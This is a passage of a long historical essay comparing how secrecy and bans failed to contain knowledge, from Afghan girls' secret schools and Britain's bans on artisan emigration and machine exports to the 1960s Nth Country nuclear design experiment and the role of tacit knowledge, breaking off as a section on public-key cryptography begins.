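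Thousands of secret programmes now operate in Afghanistan, according to Peltier's *New York Times* report *Inside Afghanistan's secret schools for girls isolated under Taliban rule*, which is based on more than fifty interviews. One classroom lies behind a hidden passage in an ordinary primary school. When the Taliban arrived without warning during a physics exam in July, the principal locked the door and the 14 young women inside kept writing in silence. Younger girls have stayed in school by failing grade six on purpose.

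Many officials tolerate the schools, much as officials in Ireland did. One principal gives free places to the sons of Taliban intelligence officers, and a pupil told Reid that the enforcers who twice came to her class take bribes from the school. But this tolerance is unreliable. The authorities detained one of Durrani's colleagues in 2024 and, she says, tortured the person for almost six months. They also jailed a head teacher after a tip-off, then released him when local elders intervened. Pakteen and Shapour, in *The Daily Hustle*, describe a young woman whose village home school was running in June 2023. A year and a half later, she received an order to close it.

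### Lessons by phone and radio

As the pressure grew, many schools moved online. SOLAx, which grew out of an Afghan girls' boarding school now in Rwanda, launched in 2024 and sends free lessons over WhatsApp. By 2026 it had more than 42,000 learners, equal to less than 2 percent of the number of girls UNESCO counts as excluded.

Enrolment also overstates attendance. Flying Wings, an online school that volunteers started in 2022, enrolled 500 pupils in its first year, but only 20 to 25 percent of them attended. After the school gave pupils and teachers a short course in using the system, attendance rose to 65 percent. Some girls still have to walk two hours to reach a signal, and others share a parent's phone. One online school charges most families about 1,000 afghanis ($15) a month, and the internet connection costs them about the same, in a country where one family in three needs food aid.

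Radio reaches homes that the internet does not. In *Bridging the Divide?*, Akram found girls in very conservative districts, including some who had never been to school, following radio lessons with workbooks and the help of a literate relative. The stations offer no consistent accreditation, and Akram does not think radio lessons can prepare a girl for higher study or a profession.

So far the Taliban have not banned online lessons. In September 2025 their leader, Hibatullah Akhundzada, ordered a complete internet shutdown, but businessmen and senior Taliban got it reversed within days. The lessons probably survived because the economy depended on the same network.

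Nobody counts how many older girls are still studying, but Peltier says only a tiny fraction get a secondary education in secret schools.

### What the pupils learn

There is very little evidence on learning, and the best available numbers concern broadcast lessons. In one evaluation of lessons in biology, chemistry and mathematics, about half of the children who received no extra encouragement tuned in, and their test scores rose by 37 percent over the season. They had started with very little knowledge of these subjects. The figure also compares the same children before and after the season, so some of the gain may have come from something other than the lessons.

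A stronger test is under way in a randomised trial of 2,399 Afghan children aged 7 to 16, which Angrist and colleagues registered as *Delivering Foundational Skills, Mentorship, and Agency through Remote Instruction* (2026). One group received a weekly phone lesson in reading and arithmetic for eight weeks, another received conversation of the same length with a teacher, and the rest received nothing. The trial should show whether phone lessons work, but only for basic skills.

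Pupils at the secret schools describe teaching of mixed quality. Ghazal told Reid that at her old school she would have had a specialist for each of her five subjects. Now one teacher covers all five and is weak in some of them, so the class fills the gaps with Google and ChatGPT. Naharnet's *Afghan women defy Taliban bans by opening secret schools, running small businesses* (2026) describes a Kabul home school where a 20-year-old and her teenage sister, neither with any training, teach about thirty pupils what the sisters learned before the ban.

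Secret schools should be compared with the schools that closed, which often taught poorly. *Enrolling girls without learning*, which tested girls in state schools before the ban, found that they gained almost no basic numeracy between grades six and nine. Legal primary schools are struggling too. UNESCO estimates that nine in ten Afghan ten-year-olds cannot read a text suited to their age. A good secret school may therefore teach its few pupils more than many girls learned in legal schools, though nobody has measured this.

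### How much teachers and books decide

Like Frederick Douglass, pupils in both countries relied on outside sources, getting almost everything they learned from teachers and texts that already existed. Learning was easy for the first learner, because a dismissed teacher could keep teaching. The number of people the teaching reached differs greatly.

The Afghan ban is plainly not weaker than the Irish one was, even though Afghanistan has more teachers and books to draw on. It has teachers trained over twenty years, more abroad who can teach by video, and a free library on every connected phone, while an Irish master had a few books and a barn. Teachers and books seem to be necessary for a large clandestine school system, but far from sufficient.

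One likely reason is that the Irish law excluded whole families, while the Afghan one excludes only daughters. Irish parents paid the schoolmaster, and the priest usually approved of him, so he had little to fear from his neighbours. An Afghan girl may need protection from her own family. One father reported a school to the Taliban because his daughter had refused a child marriage to keep studying. Another beat his daughter and told her there was no point in going to school.

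The financial return on lessons also differs. An Irish farmer's son who could read English and keep accounts did better at market. The Taliban have barred women from most jobs, so an Afghan family that pays for a daughter's lessons gets much less back. Policing is closer in Afghanistan, where inspectors visit schools regularly and pupils may have to pass checkpoints on the way to class.

Afghanistan's supply of teachers may also shrink. In Ireland, a hedge school could train a clever pupil as a master within a few years, so the ban never exhausted the supply. UNICEF's *Restrictions on girls’ education and women’s employment in Afghanistan* (2026) estimates that the country could lose up to 20,000 women teachers by 2030. A girl who finished grade six in 2021 is now nearly an adult, and she has only a primary education to pass on unless someone has taught her in secret. Online pupils in higher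 grades have begun to tutor younger ones, which helps, but five years is too short to tell whether they can replace the women who are leaving.

### Medicine and other trained professions

Reading, arithmetic and even school algebra need only a teacher, a text and a room. Medicine also needs laboratories, patients, supervisors and an authority to license graduates, so a village cannot teach it in secret.

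Mina, who teaches maths, English and biology in a secret school in eastern Afghanistan, had wanted to be a doctor. After the Taliban took over, she trained as a midwife instead, until they ended that training too. LEARN Afghan still offers some midwifery training, but Durrani says it can take only 15 of every 100 girls. UNICEF expects the country to lose up to 5,400 women health workers by 2030, and secret schools have no way to replace them. Certificates are easier to provide. Education Bridge for Afghanistan now examines pupils from more than 250 partner schools and awards diplomas, some aligned with British qualifications. A diploma can get a girl into a foreign university if she can leave the country and pay for her studies.

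Irish Catholics faced a similar limit and also went abroad. Colleges in France, Spain and the Low Countries trained their priests throughout the penal era, despite the act of 1695. This worked for the Church because a few hundred students could supply a country's clergy. Afghan girls have far fewer places to go. In 2023 the boarding school in Rwanda received more than 2,000 applications from them and had room for 31.

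## British bans on emigrating artisans and exported machines

In eighteenth-century Britain, some artisans who could teach valuable skills wanted to move abroad, whereas Irish student priests and some Afghan girls had to go abroad to reach a teacher. Foreign governments badly wanted British skills in metalwork, watchmaking and later machine spinning, and a few artisans could start a rival industry by moving to France or America. Parliament banned such moves from 1719 to 1824. It also banned the export of machines, beginning with a single kind in 1696, and repealed the last of these bans in 1843.

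### What Parliament banned

The machine whose export Britain banned in 1696 was a frame for knitting silk stockings. In an August 1843 debate recorded in Hansard's *House Of Commons*, the minister moving the final repeal pointed out that the old act called the craft a "mystery", as if Britain could keep it to itself.

The act of 1719 restricted the recruitment and emigration of artisans. Luddite Bicentenary's *12th April 1814* (2014) reproduces the government's summary of the laws. Anyone who recruited a wool worker, metalworker or watchmaker for a foreign country faced a fine of up to £100 and three months in prison. Artisans already working abroad had six months to come home after a warning from a British diplomat. Those who stayed lost their property in Britain, their right to inherit and their status as British subjects.

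In 1750 Parliament raised the recruiter's penalty to £500 and a year in prison for each worker, extended it to every trade, and banned the export of tools for making wool and silk. Between 1774 and 1786 it extended the export ban to machinery for cotton, iron and steel, including models and plans.

The restrictions on workers applied only to countries outside the king's dominions, so a Lancashire spinner could legally move to the American colonies but not to France. The 1750 ban on exporting tools made the same exception. The government's summary of the later acts mentions no such exception, which suggests that from 1774 colonists could hire an English cotton spinner but not import the spinner's machine. When Britain recognised American independence in 1783, the United States became a foreign country and both kinds of ban applied in full.

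The London Gazette, the government's official newspaper, printed a warning to artisans in 1773 and an almost identical one in 1814. Both began by acknowledging that several artisans had already gone abroad illegally.

### Samuel Slater's spinning machines

Samuel Slater (1768–1835) was apprenticed to Jedediah Strutt, a partner of the inventor Richard Arkwright. Arkwright's water frame, patented in 1769, drew out cotton between pairs of rollers and continuously twisted it into strong thread. Arkwright also had a machine for carding, the combing that straightens tangled cotton fibres before they can be spun.

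Slater decided to leave Britain after reading in a newspaper that Pennsylvania had rewarded John Hague for building a carding machine. *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* (Jeremy, 1973) dates the £100 award to October 1788. Slater sailed to New York in 1789 and took a job with a manufacturing company there. *Economic Independence and the Encouragement of Manufactures* (Garmon) says he left the company after three weeks because he found its machinery "not worth using".

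On 2 December 1789 Slater wrote to Moses Brown, a Quaker merchant in Rhode Island who had bought spinning machines that did not work. Slater said he had had "an oversight, of Sir Richard Arkwright's works", according to the letter as quoted in Housman's *Slater Mill and Rhode Island System*. Brown offered him the profits of the first six months if he could build the machines and keep them running.

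Slater carried the design in his memory because British law forbade the export of drawings, but he needed other people to build the machinery. He arrived in January 1790 and worked with two local craftsmen, the carpenter Sylvanus Brown and the blacksmith Oziel Wilkinson. According to the Historical Marker Database, they built the carding machine's frame, rollers and pulleys of wood and used wooden patterns to make the iron parts. The encyclopedia entry *Slater, Samuel* reports that the machinery failed its first test and that Slater needed Brown's help to fix it.

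Accounts differ on how long this took. The Rhode Island Historical Society gives two months for the first water-powered machines and notes that sources disagree about whether Slater altered Moses Brown's machines or started again. The encyclopedia entry gives a year. New World Encyclopedia's *Samuel Slater* dates the opening of the first successful mill to 20 December 1790, while Lehigh University's *Samuel Slater* gives 1793. The dates probably mark different stages, from a working machine to regular production to a permanent mill. Going by the 1790 dates, Slater needed between two months and a year after reaching Rhode Island.

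The skill then spread slowly. Garmon cites an estimate that the country had only fifteen spinning mills in 1808 and that Slater, his partners and his former employees owned half of them.

### Francis Cabot Lowell's power loom

Unlike Slater, who had spent years in the trade he took abroad, Francis Cabot Lowell was a Massachusetts businessman who visited Britain in 1810 and wanted to know how its factories wove cloth by machine. Mill owners built high walls and swore their workers to secrecy, but they admitted Lowell, who had good letters of introduction and was in poor health. Christopher Klein writes on History.com that Lowell took no notes, asked few questions and memorised the design of the power loom. The acts punished recruiters, emigrating workers and exporters, so a foreigner who memorised a loom's design seems to have broken none of them.

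Back in the United States, Lowell worked with the mechanic Paul Moody and, according to The World's *The US complains that others steal its technology* (2014), a clockmaker. They had to work out the parts Lowell could not have seen or remembered, and they improved on the British loom. In 1814 Lowell opened a mill at Waltham, Massachusetts, that turned raw cotton into finished cloth under one roof. This was three or four years after his spying, which Jeremy dates to 1810–11.

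American manufacturers did not depend on Lowell's visit for power looms. Jeremy found that a Delaware cotton firm looking for power looms in the spring of 1814 learned of three in Philadelphia. One belonged to Thomas Siddall, who had close ties to immigrant families from Lancashire. His loom had a device that stopped it when the shuttle jammed. An English engineer in the city recognised the device as one that Robert Miller, a Scot, had patented in 1796. So if the mill owners had turned Lowell away, other Americans would still have had power looms in the year he opened his mill.

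### Machines without mechanics

Joseph Hague, John's brother, sailed legally from Liverpool to Philadelphia in 1774 and within a year built a spinning jenny there, a hand-driven machine that spun several threads at once. In 1783 he acquired newer carding and spinning machines, probably smuggled from Liverpool, but could not make them work. They included a spinning mule, which could spin finer thread than the water frame.

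Despite his experience, Hague could not assemble the mule. In *Joseph Hague to John Adams, 13 May 1790*, he complained that British agents had obtained the machines while he was away and sent them back to England. The machines left in 1787, after sitting unused for four years. The Pennsylvania legislature was alarmed enough to pass its own ban on exporting textile machines in 1788, with fines for artisans who left.

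Jeremy concludes from this episode that a new kind of machine was of little use abroad without a mechanic who understood it. Much of the mechanic's knowledge was tacit, meaning that it was hard to write down and people passed it on through practice and contact. Jeremy argues that once a country had some of these mechanics, it could pick up later improvements from plans, models or single machines.

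In 1824 a parliamentary committee asked what the French needed to copy an English machine, and British experts disagreed about how much progress foreigners had made. Henry Maudslay and other London engineers thought that drawings from an encyclopaedia would be enough. Manufacturers from Manchester, Glasgow and Norfolk said that even a model would be inadequate and that the French would need a full-size machine. William Fairbairn, a Manchester millwright, said the French had obtained English machines but "failed in setting them to work". Jeremy suspects that Maudslay, who had built little textile machinery, was judging foreigners by his own exceptional ability.

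### French recruiters

The French government understood early that it needed skilled workers. John Law, the Scottish financier who ran France's finances around 1720, had British artisans recruited for French workshops. The six-month warning worked at first, and British diplomats got artisans in France to come home. Then some of Law's chief recruiters returned to France, and British artisans began moving there again.

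In *Industrial Espionage and Technology Transfer*, which draws largely on unpublished archives, the historian John Harris found that France went on acquiring key British workers, machines and methods despite the act of 1719, above all in trades that used coal. One of its main agents was John Holker, a Catholic from near Manchester who supported the exiled Stuart kings. According to ERIH's *ON EARLY TECHNOLOGY TRANSFER*, he spent several decades collecting samples of British tools, products and minerals for the French Bureau of Commerce and persuading experienced workers to emigrate.

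Witnesses told the 1824 committee that French employers or their agents still came to English workshops, probably at meal times or closing time, and offered high wages. The employers then tried to keep these workers in France with contracts, debts and a passport system. Some employers sent workers back to England to fetch the latest machines and recruit more colleagues.

### Oaths, seizures and licences

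In *Damming the Flood*, Jeremy (1977) studied the British side using the records of the Board of Trade, which coordinated enforcement. He concluded that the policy became steadily more contradictory and harder to enforce, although the officials responsible were often ingenious.

Garmon, drawing largely on Jeremy's research, describes some of the difficulties of enforcing the bans. Six departments shared the work and disagreed about who counted as an artisan. From 1795 the captain of a foreign ship had to give a port officer a list of passengers and their occupations, and at first officials applied this rule so strictly that few foreign ships could leave. But artisans travelled under false names. Some smugglers took machines apart and labelled them as farm equipment, and others sent them through Ireland, where the rules were looser. More than 100,000 people left Ulster for the United States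 between 1783 and 1812, many of them skilled textile workers, though nobody seems to know how many the law covered.

Emigrants could also lie under oath. Samuel Mearbeck, who reached Boston with his cutlery tools, wrote home in 1817 that American customs officers had asked how he got out of England without swearing falsely. He answered by quoting the poet Samuel Butler, that whoever imposes an oath makes it. Jeremy reports that the officers laughed and asked him to repeat it so they could write it down.

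Parliament let artisans emigrate in 1824 but kept the ban on exporting many machines, and from 1825 the Board of Trade decided which ones to license. Hansard's *exportation of machinery*, the record of a Commons debate in February 1841, shows how badly the licensing worked. The Board's head, William Huskisson, had decided to allow heavy machines that used a lot of metal and hold back light, ingenious ones. One member had heard that in practice officials checked whether the driving screw was an inch and a half thick.

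The Board also allowed "tools" to be exported freely, including the large lathes and planing machines used to make other machines. Emerson Tennent, the MP for Belfast, compared this to giving foreigners the tree and refusing them the fruit. Recorded exports of machinery rose from about £60,000 in 1831 to £387,000 in 1840.

Smugglers handled much of the rest, and their prices are the best available measure of the ban's strength. In 1841 the machine-makers said smuggling added 40 to 50 percent to the cost of bulky machinery, 10 to 25 percent for small machinery, and an average of 25 percent for everything in a cotton mill. One exporter shipped five hundred blades for finishing woollen cloth as "chaff cutters" and boasted about it. Another told the Board that he did not care whether he got a licence, because the machine would leave the country within 24 hours anyway.

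Seizures did little to raise these prices. According to the account given in the 1843 debate, customs officers usually caught only some of a machine's parts, which were worthless alone. When the government sold them, the original owner could buy them back for a nominal sum and then export them. The machine-makers had reason to make smuggling sound easy because they wanted the ban repealed, but a customs official named Deane gave the same evidence in 1824 and 1841.

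### How much time the bans bought

Comparing dates gives the simplest estimate of the delay. The jenny reached Philadelphia within five years of its British patent, while artisans could still move to the colonies legally. Under the ban, Arkwright's water frame took 21 years to work successfully in Rhode Island, and Miller's loom device took 18 to reach Philadelphia. That might suggest that the ban delayed the Americans by around fifteen years.

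But this figure is almost certainly too high. The jenny was a small hand machine, while Arkwright's water frame needed a water wheel, a building and a lot of money. The Revolutionary War also took up eight of the 21 years. For much of that time the frame had no obvious buyer in America, since many Americans doubted that factories could be profitable. In 1788 Thomas Jefferson wrote that manufactures could not succeed in the United States because labour cost too much.

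The wait was much shorter once Americans were willing to pay. Pennsylvania rewarded Hague in October 1788, and Slater read about it, left the following year, and had machines running in 1790. He would have needed most of those roughly two years even without a ban. Slater is a biased example, because people who emigrated successfully are more likely to be remembered than those who stayed home. A Glasgow stocking-maker warned Alexander Hamilton in 1790 that others like him would not emigrate without help, because the passage was expensive and they risked prison.

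The slow growth after 1790 is stronger evidence that markets mattered more. Slater had already brought his knowledge to Rhode Island and was training others, so the British ban can hardly explain why there were only fifteen mills eighteen years later. High American wages drew English workers but also made mills expensive to run. American promoters also struggled to adapt English methods to local conditions. The Society for Establishing Useful Manufactures, which Hamilton supported, had to abandon its factory in 1796, which Garmon blames on mismanagement and a failure to adapt British methods.

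For the Philadelphia region, Jeremy attributes the timing of technology transfer to market forces, technical limits, and deliberate efforts to encourage or discourage it. No one appears to have measured these effects separately. On this evidence, the bans probably delayed the first working copy of a given machine by a few years at most and raised the cost of every later one.

Foreign manufacturers could pay much more for machinery. Tennent described a new linen-yarn mill in Ghent with 10,000 spindles that cost £80,000, or £8 a spindle, when better machinery cost £4 10s to £5 a spindle in Belfast. Belgian iron and coal also cost more, so the ban explains only part of the gap. The minister in 1843 thought the effect on the price of cloth was trivial. He estimated that legal British machines would save a foreign manufacturer 5 to 10 percent on machinery after carriage and import duties. Machinery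 made up at most about 5 percent of the value of the goods, so the saving on cloth would be 0.25 to 0.5 percent. He was arguing for repeal, so he had reason to choose low figures.

By then the ban was also helping the foreign machine-makers it was meant to hold back. Belgian firms exported £69,000 of machinery in 1834 and £236,000 in 1838, although 1838 was a year of heavy speculation. They might have done as well without the ban, since machine-making tends to grow up near factories. Zurich offers a rough test, because Britain had begun to license exports of cotton machinery while still banning exports of flax machinery. British machine-makers reported that Zurich's workshops then stopped making cotton machinery because they could not compete with Lancashire. Zurich's buyers of flax machinery said they would order from Leeds if exporters could ship it without risk, and otherwise from France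 and Belgium.

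## Nuclear secrecy and the Nth Country Experiment

Britain's bans covered people and machines, but after the Second World War the United States tried to control information, including information that nobody had yet worked out. In the 1960s a US weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists to design an atomic bomb from published sources, to see how much protection the secrecy gave.

### Secret from the moment of creation

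The Manhattan Project, the Army's wartime programme to build the atomic bomb, worked under strict secrecy. *Security Classification of Information* (Quist, 1989) explains that Congress kept those controls in peacetime through the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which also moved nuclear matters to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The Act created a category called Restricted Data, which covers "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons" (quoted in Physics World). It also covers data on fissile material, the nuclear fuel that bombs and reactors need.

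The definition does not mention who produced the data. Most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them. But the historian Alex Wellerstein points out that, on one reading of the Act, information about nuclear weapons is "born secret", even if a private citizen works it out alone.

The US government had already disclosed a good deal. In 1945 it published the Smyth Report, an official history that outlined the project in general terms, partly to inform public debate. The bombings of Japan had revealed a more useful fact, that the bomb worked. Burr (2003), in *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns*, quotes General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, as testifying that this was "the big secret". Groves thought it told the world's physicists more than anything else could have.

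The best-known attempt to enforce the rule against an outsider failed. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing conjectures about the hydrogen bomb by Howard Morland, who had no security clearance or access to Restricted Data. The government eventually dropped the case. Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* asks whether something Morland could uncover had been a secret at all. The lawsuit drew attention to the article and in effect confirmed some of its guesses. A student helping the American Civil Liberties Union also found a mistakenly declassified weapons report on the open shelves of the library at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory.

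### The rules of the experiment

In the 1950s American intelligence analysts wondered which country would be the fourth to get the bomb. After France became the fourth in 1960, the analysts began to speak of an "Nth country". President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s.

The Nth Country Experiment began in spring 1964 at the laboratory in Livermore, California, the younger of the two American centres for weapons design. Much of what the public knows about it comes from documents that the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute in Washington, obtained and published. Its January 2025 release included a heavily redacted Livermore report, *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969).

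The organisers wanted to know the minimum a small country would need to design a nuclear weapon. They asked for a "credible" design with a "militarily significant" yield (explosive power). They never put a number on the yield, and specified in the proposal only that a few such weapons should significantly affect a small nation's foreign relations.

David Dobson and David Pipkorn started work half-time in 1964. Robert Selden joined them full-time a year later, and Pipkorn left in 1966. All three had received their PhDs in 1964 and had no training in several of the subjects they would need. Selden, for instance, had studied liquid helium.

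The physicists could read anything unclassified and ask the laboratory's staff to run calculations or experiments, which had to rely on published information and techniques. The staff answered only what they were asked. W. J. Frank, the weapons designer who introduced the later briefings, compared the staff to a New Englander who tells a tourist that the road goes to Boston but doesn't mention that the tourist is driving the wrong way.

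The physicists communicated with the supervising committee only in writing. The organisers worried that the physicists would learn whether an idea was any good from an expert's "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions". This was sensible, because such a hint can save months of work without containing any fact that a censor could delete.

Under the born-secret rule, the physicists needed security clearances for their own ideas, even though they were not allowed to see secrets. Someone joked that their briefing should be classified as "Unclassified-Restricted Data".

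### How good the design was

Dobson and Selden finished the design in December 1966, after about two and a half years. The project took about three person-years of work, but almost half of that went into the final report and other documents, so the design itself took little more than one and a half person-years.

In April 1967 the laboratory gave the pair the results of a hypothetical test. The committee threw a small party with a cake that read "Welcome to the Club". By then China had become the fifth nuclear power, so the party celebrated "N = 6".

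Frederick Douglass, the pupils of the hedge schools and Samuel Slater's American backers all learned from people who already had the knowledge. Dobson and Selden mostly re-derived it themselves. Published work supplied many of the pieces, but they had to choose among them and fit them together. The summary of the experiment also mentions "possible security leak[s]" that the physicists noticed at the laboratory and in print. Censors removed the details, so outside readers cannot tell how much these helped.

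It is also hard to tell whether the design would have worked. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, observed that only the designers expressed confidence in it in the redacted summary. Two Livermore reviewers found that two of the designers' figures disagreed with the laboratory's calculations, and they thought confidence in the predicted yield was unwarranted. The main evidence of success was Dobson's recollection, told to a journalist decades later, that Frank had said the explosion would have been "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima". Wellerstein suspected that the explosion would have been much smaller, if the device exploded at all.

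The documents released in 2025 somewhat strengthen the case that the experiment succeeded. In the briefing, given soon after the experiment, Frank stated as an unclassified fact that it had succeeded. The State Department described the design as "workable" in an announcement. Both statements came from the organisers or from officials who had heard their account, and the technical reasons are still secret. But Frank and his colleagues knew how real weapons performed, so their judgement deserves more weight than the designers' confidence. Dobson may have misremembered when he learned the outcome. He recalled learning it only after the last briefing, but according to the 1969 report, the laboratory gave the pair their test results in April 1967.

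### What the experiment left out

At one briefing, someone asked whether any three physicists could have done it, and Frank suggested not. The laboratory selected its staff strictly and its postdoctoral researchers even more strictly, and these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. Since only one team took part, we also cannot estimate how often similar teams would fail.

The physicists knew they had two advantages over the Manhattan Project scientists. They could draw on a large relevant literature published since 1945, and they knew from the start that a bomb could be built. The experiment could not measure how much knowing this helped, because by 1964 every physicist knew it.

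History gives some idea of how much it helps to know that a bomb can be built. In *Knowing Machines*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi report that French, German and Soviet physicists generally did not share their British and American counterparts' wartime confidence that it could be done. The German and Soviet governments doubted that a bomb was feasible enough to justify spending on the American scale. Within months of Hiroshima, the Soviet Union had turned a modest research effort into a top-priority programme. Britain's first test in 1952 helped persuade the French that they could build a bomb too, and China's in 1964 encouraged less industrialised countries. Later programmes could also save money by pursuing one approach known to work instead of several that might not.

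The experiment's largest omission was the production of fissile material, which the organisers deliberately excluded along with engineering and fabrication. According to an estimate in one appendix, a plant to produce the material would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, and would need several hundred staff. By contrast, three people produced the design using a library and Livermore's computers.

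In other ways the rules made the task harder than it would be for a real government. A country could hire more people, let them talk freely to one another and run its own experiments. The physicists also chose the harder of two known approaches, partly because it was more interesting, and admitted that they could have finished the other much sooner. The reviewers noted that a government in a hurry might have chosen differently. So people this able could have done it in less than three person-years.

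### Tacit knowledge

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) makes the most serious argument that a paper design is far from enough to build a nuclear weapon. It distinguishes explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and copy, from tacit knowledge, such as the skills British mechanics took abroad. Its standard example of tacit knowledge is riding a bicycle, which most riders could not explain and children learn through practice.

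The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who had emigrated to Britain and who summarized it as "we can know more than we can tell". According to Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Polanyi's purpose was political. He wanted to show that governments could not plan science because they could never possess the personal knowledge on which it depends. The idea has outlived that argument because it explains some persistent facts about how laboratories work. For example, in the 1930s Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley published many papers on the cyclotron, a machine for accelerating particles, yet other laboratories often could not build one without hiring one of Lawrence's students.

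Unlike a text, a skill lasts only as long as people practise and teach it. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if weapons design stopped for about two generations, the skill might disappear. Later designers would have to reinvent much of the work even with the old documents, and in that limited sense the world could "uninvent" nuclear weapons.

### The evidence for it

Physicists underestimated the practical work of building the first atomic bomb. Eugene Wigner advised a friend not to join Los Alamos because, once the material was available, putting a bomb together would be easy. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, thought that about six people could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later it had about 3,000 technical staff, many of them working on practical problems.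 The Nth Country Experiment makes Oppenheimer's guess look more plausible, but the guess covered only the theory, which turned out to be a small part of the job.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of weapons laboratories. The designers said that even the best computer programs left a great deal to judgement, which newcomers learned by working beside experienced colleagues. A new designer took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One designer tried to write a classified textbook on the subject but gave up because it was "too dynamic". The designers had some reason to stress their own importance, since many were arguing against a ban on nuclear tests. But neither the colleagues who favoured a ban nor the computer specialists denied the role of judgement.

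The spread of the bomb from country to country is the third kind of evidence. The dates below come from MacKenzie.

| Country | Work began | First test | Years taken | Help with design from an earlier programme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | A detailed description from a spy |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | More than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos |
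| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | None known |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Very little |

The Soviet team set out to copy the American bomb from documents supplied by Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos. Yuli Khariton, who led the work, had to justify asking for 70 people, but eventually needed many times that number. He later said that his team had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments. British veterans of Los Alamos compiled a manual from memory to spare themselves "all the laborious Los Alamos work", but still had to redo most of it. Soviet advisers in China were so discreet that their hosts remembered them as "mute monks who would read but not speak".

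These delays are weaker evidence than they appear. Every country in the table also had to produce its own fissile material, and MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that nobody can say how long the design alone would have taken. Britain also fits their argument poorly, because it had by far the most personal contact with the Americans and still took longer than the Soviet Union. They plausibly attribute this to fewer resources and to obstruction by other parts of the British state, but if so, the delays reflect money and priority at least as much as skill.

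The Livermore case avoids that problem because the laboratory could draw on the American stock of material. When it opened in 1952, its staff had full access to the documents of Los Alamos but little experience and poor relations with the people there. Its first two tests failed, and one left the test tower standing. But Livermore had chosen not to copy its rival's designs, so the failures are weak evidence about whether the documents would have been enough. And as far as MacKenzie and Spinardi could establish, every foreign programme succeeded with its first test, which they admit counts against their view.

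Pakistan and Iraq fit the theory better. Pakistan reportedly received a proven design from China and still needed several years to master it. An American official said that having a cookbook doesn't mean you can make a cake on the first try. Iraq bought much of the equipment it wanted and searched the literature thoroughly, but it still had no weapon after some fifteen years, when the 1991 Gulf War ended the effort. Its greatest weakness was a lack of skilled people, although an Israeli air raid in 1981 had also set it back.

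### Ways around missing skill

A country can acquire much of the practical skill outside a weapons programme. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, found that successful states almost never recruited foreign weapons scientists. Instead, they sent their own graduates to foreign civilian laboratories and brought them home. Five heads of South African laboratories had trained at the same American laboratory. The states then learned the rest by trial and error. Carrigan describes how Iranian engineers lost several machines before tracing the fault to a small mistake in how technicians handled the parts. This probably delayed them by weeks.

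Dennis, writing in the CIA's journal, concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a programme slower, more expensive and more likely to fail early on, but probably does not stop it. The delay gives outsiders time to notice the programme and respond.

There may also be shortcuts to building a bomb. The former weapons designer Theodore Taylor argued in the 1970s that a small group with stolen material could make a crude device without much specialist skill. He later put his name to a more cautious analysis, which gave more weight to the experience such a group would need. Mackenzie and Spinardi accept in their newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that nothing in their research rules out a crude device, and add that South Africa took shortcuts to some extent.

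The claim that the skill could die out is harder to assess, because no country is known to have lost it and then tried to get it back. But it has become scarce. MacKenzie and Spinardi heard estimates of fifty to seventy good designers in the United States in the late 1980s. After US testing stopped, Linton Brooks, head of the agency responsible for the country's warheads, told Slate (*When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing*) that the people still at the laboratories who had taken a weapon from concept to service "could all be carried in one bus". Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a system of materials, skills and institutions. That seems more realistic than relying on forgetting alone, since people are unlikely to forget that the bomb is possible.

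### A design and a weapon

The Livermore result and the argument from tacit knowledge can be reconciled. Frank told his audiences that people after the war had wrongly believed in a secret that could pass to another country "on a few pieces of paper". He thought understanding was much harder to transfer than blueprints. His experiment showed that able people could work out a design, so secrecy protects a design only for a while. The capability to build a working weapon also requires rare material, equipment and people who have practised the work.

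The number of nuclear powers fits this distinction. Kennedy's warning of 15 or 20 by the 1970s did not come true. By the mid-1990s, MacKenzie and Spinardi counted nine countries that had built a weapon or probably could, and South Africa had since given its weapons up. If an adequate design had been the main obstacle, many more countries should have built weapons, because plenty of them had three capable physicists. Secrecy explains only a small part of the shortfall. Burr considers access to fissile material the most significant barrier, and many governments that could have built a bomb decided they were safer without one. Secret cryptographic methods lack these barriers, because anyone who works one out can use it with ordinary equipment.

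The need for practice may become a weaker barrier over time as manufacturers build skills into equipment. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work, but laboratories now buy a machine.

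## Secret cryptography and its rediscovery

Cryptography, the mathematics of keeping messages secret, is a cleaner case than the atomic bomb for measuring how long secrecy alone can hold back an idea. The timing is also well documented, because GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, dated its internal papers and academics dated their publications.

### Keys that anyone can know

For centuries, two people who wanted to write in code first had to share a secret key, which someone had to carry between them. Public-key cryptography removes that step. The recipient makes a pair of keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the published key, but only the private key will decrypt it. The method depends on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. For example, it is easy to multiply two large prime numbers but hard to recover them from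 the product.

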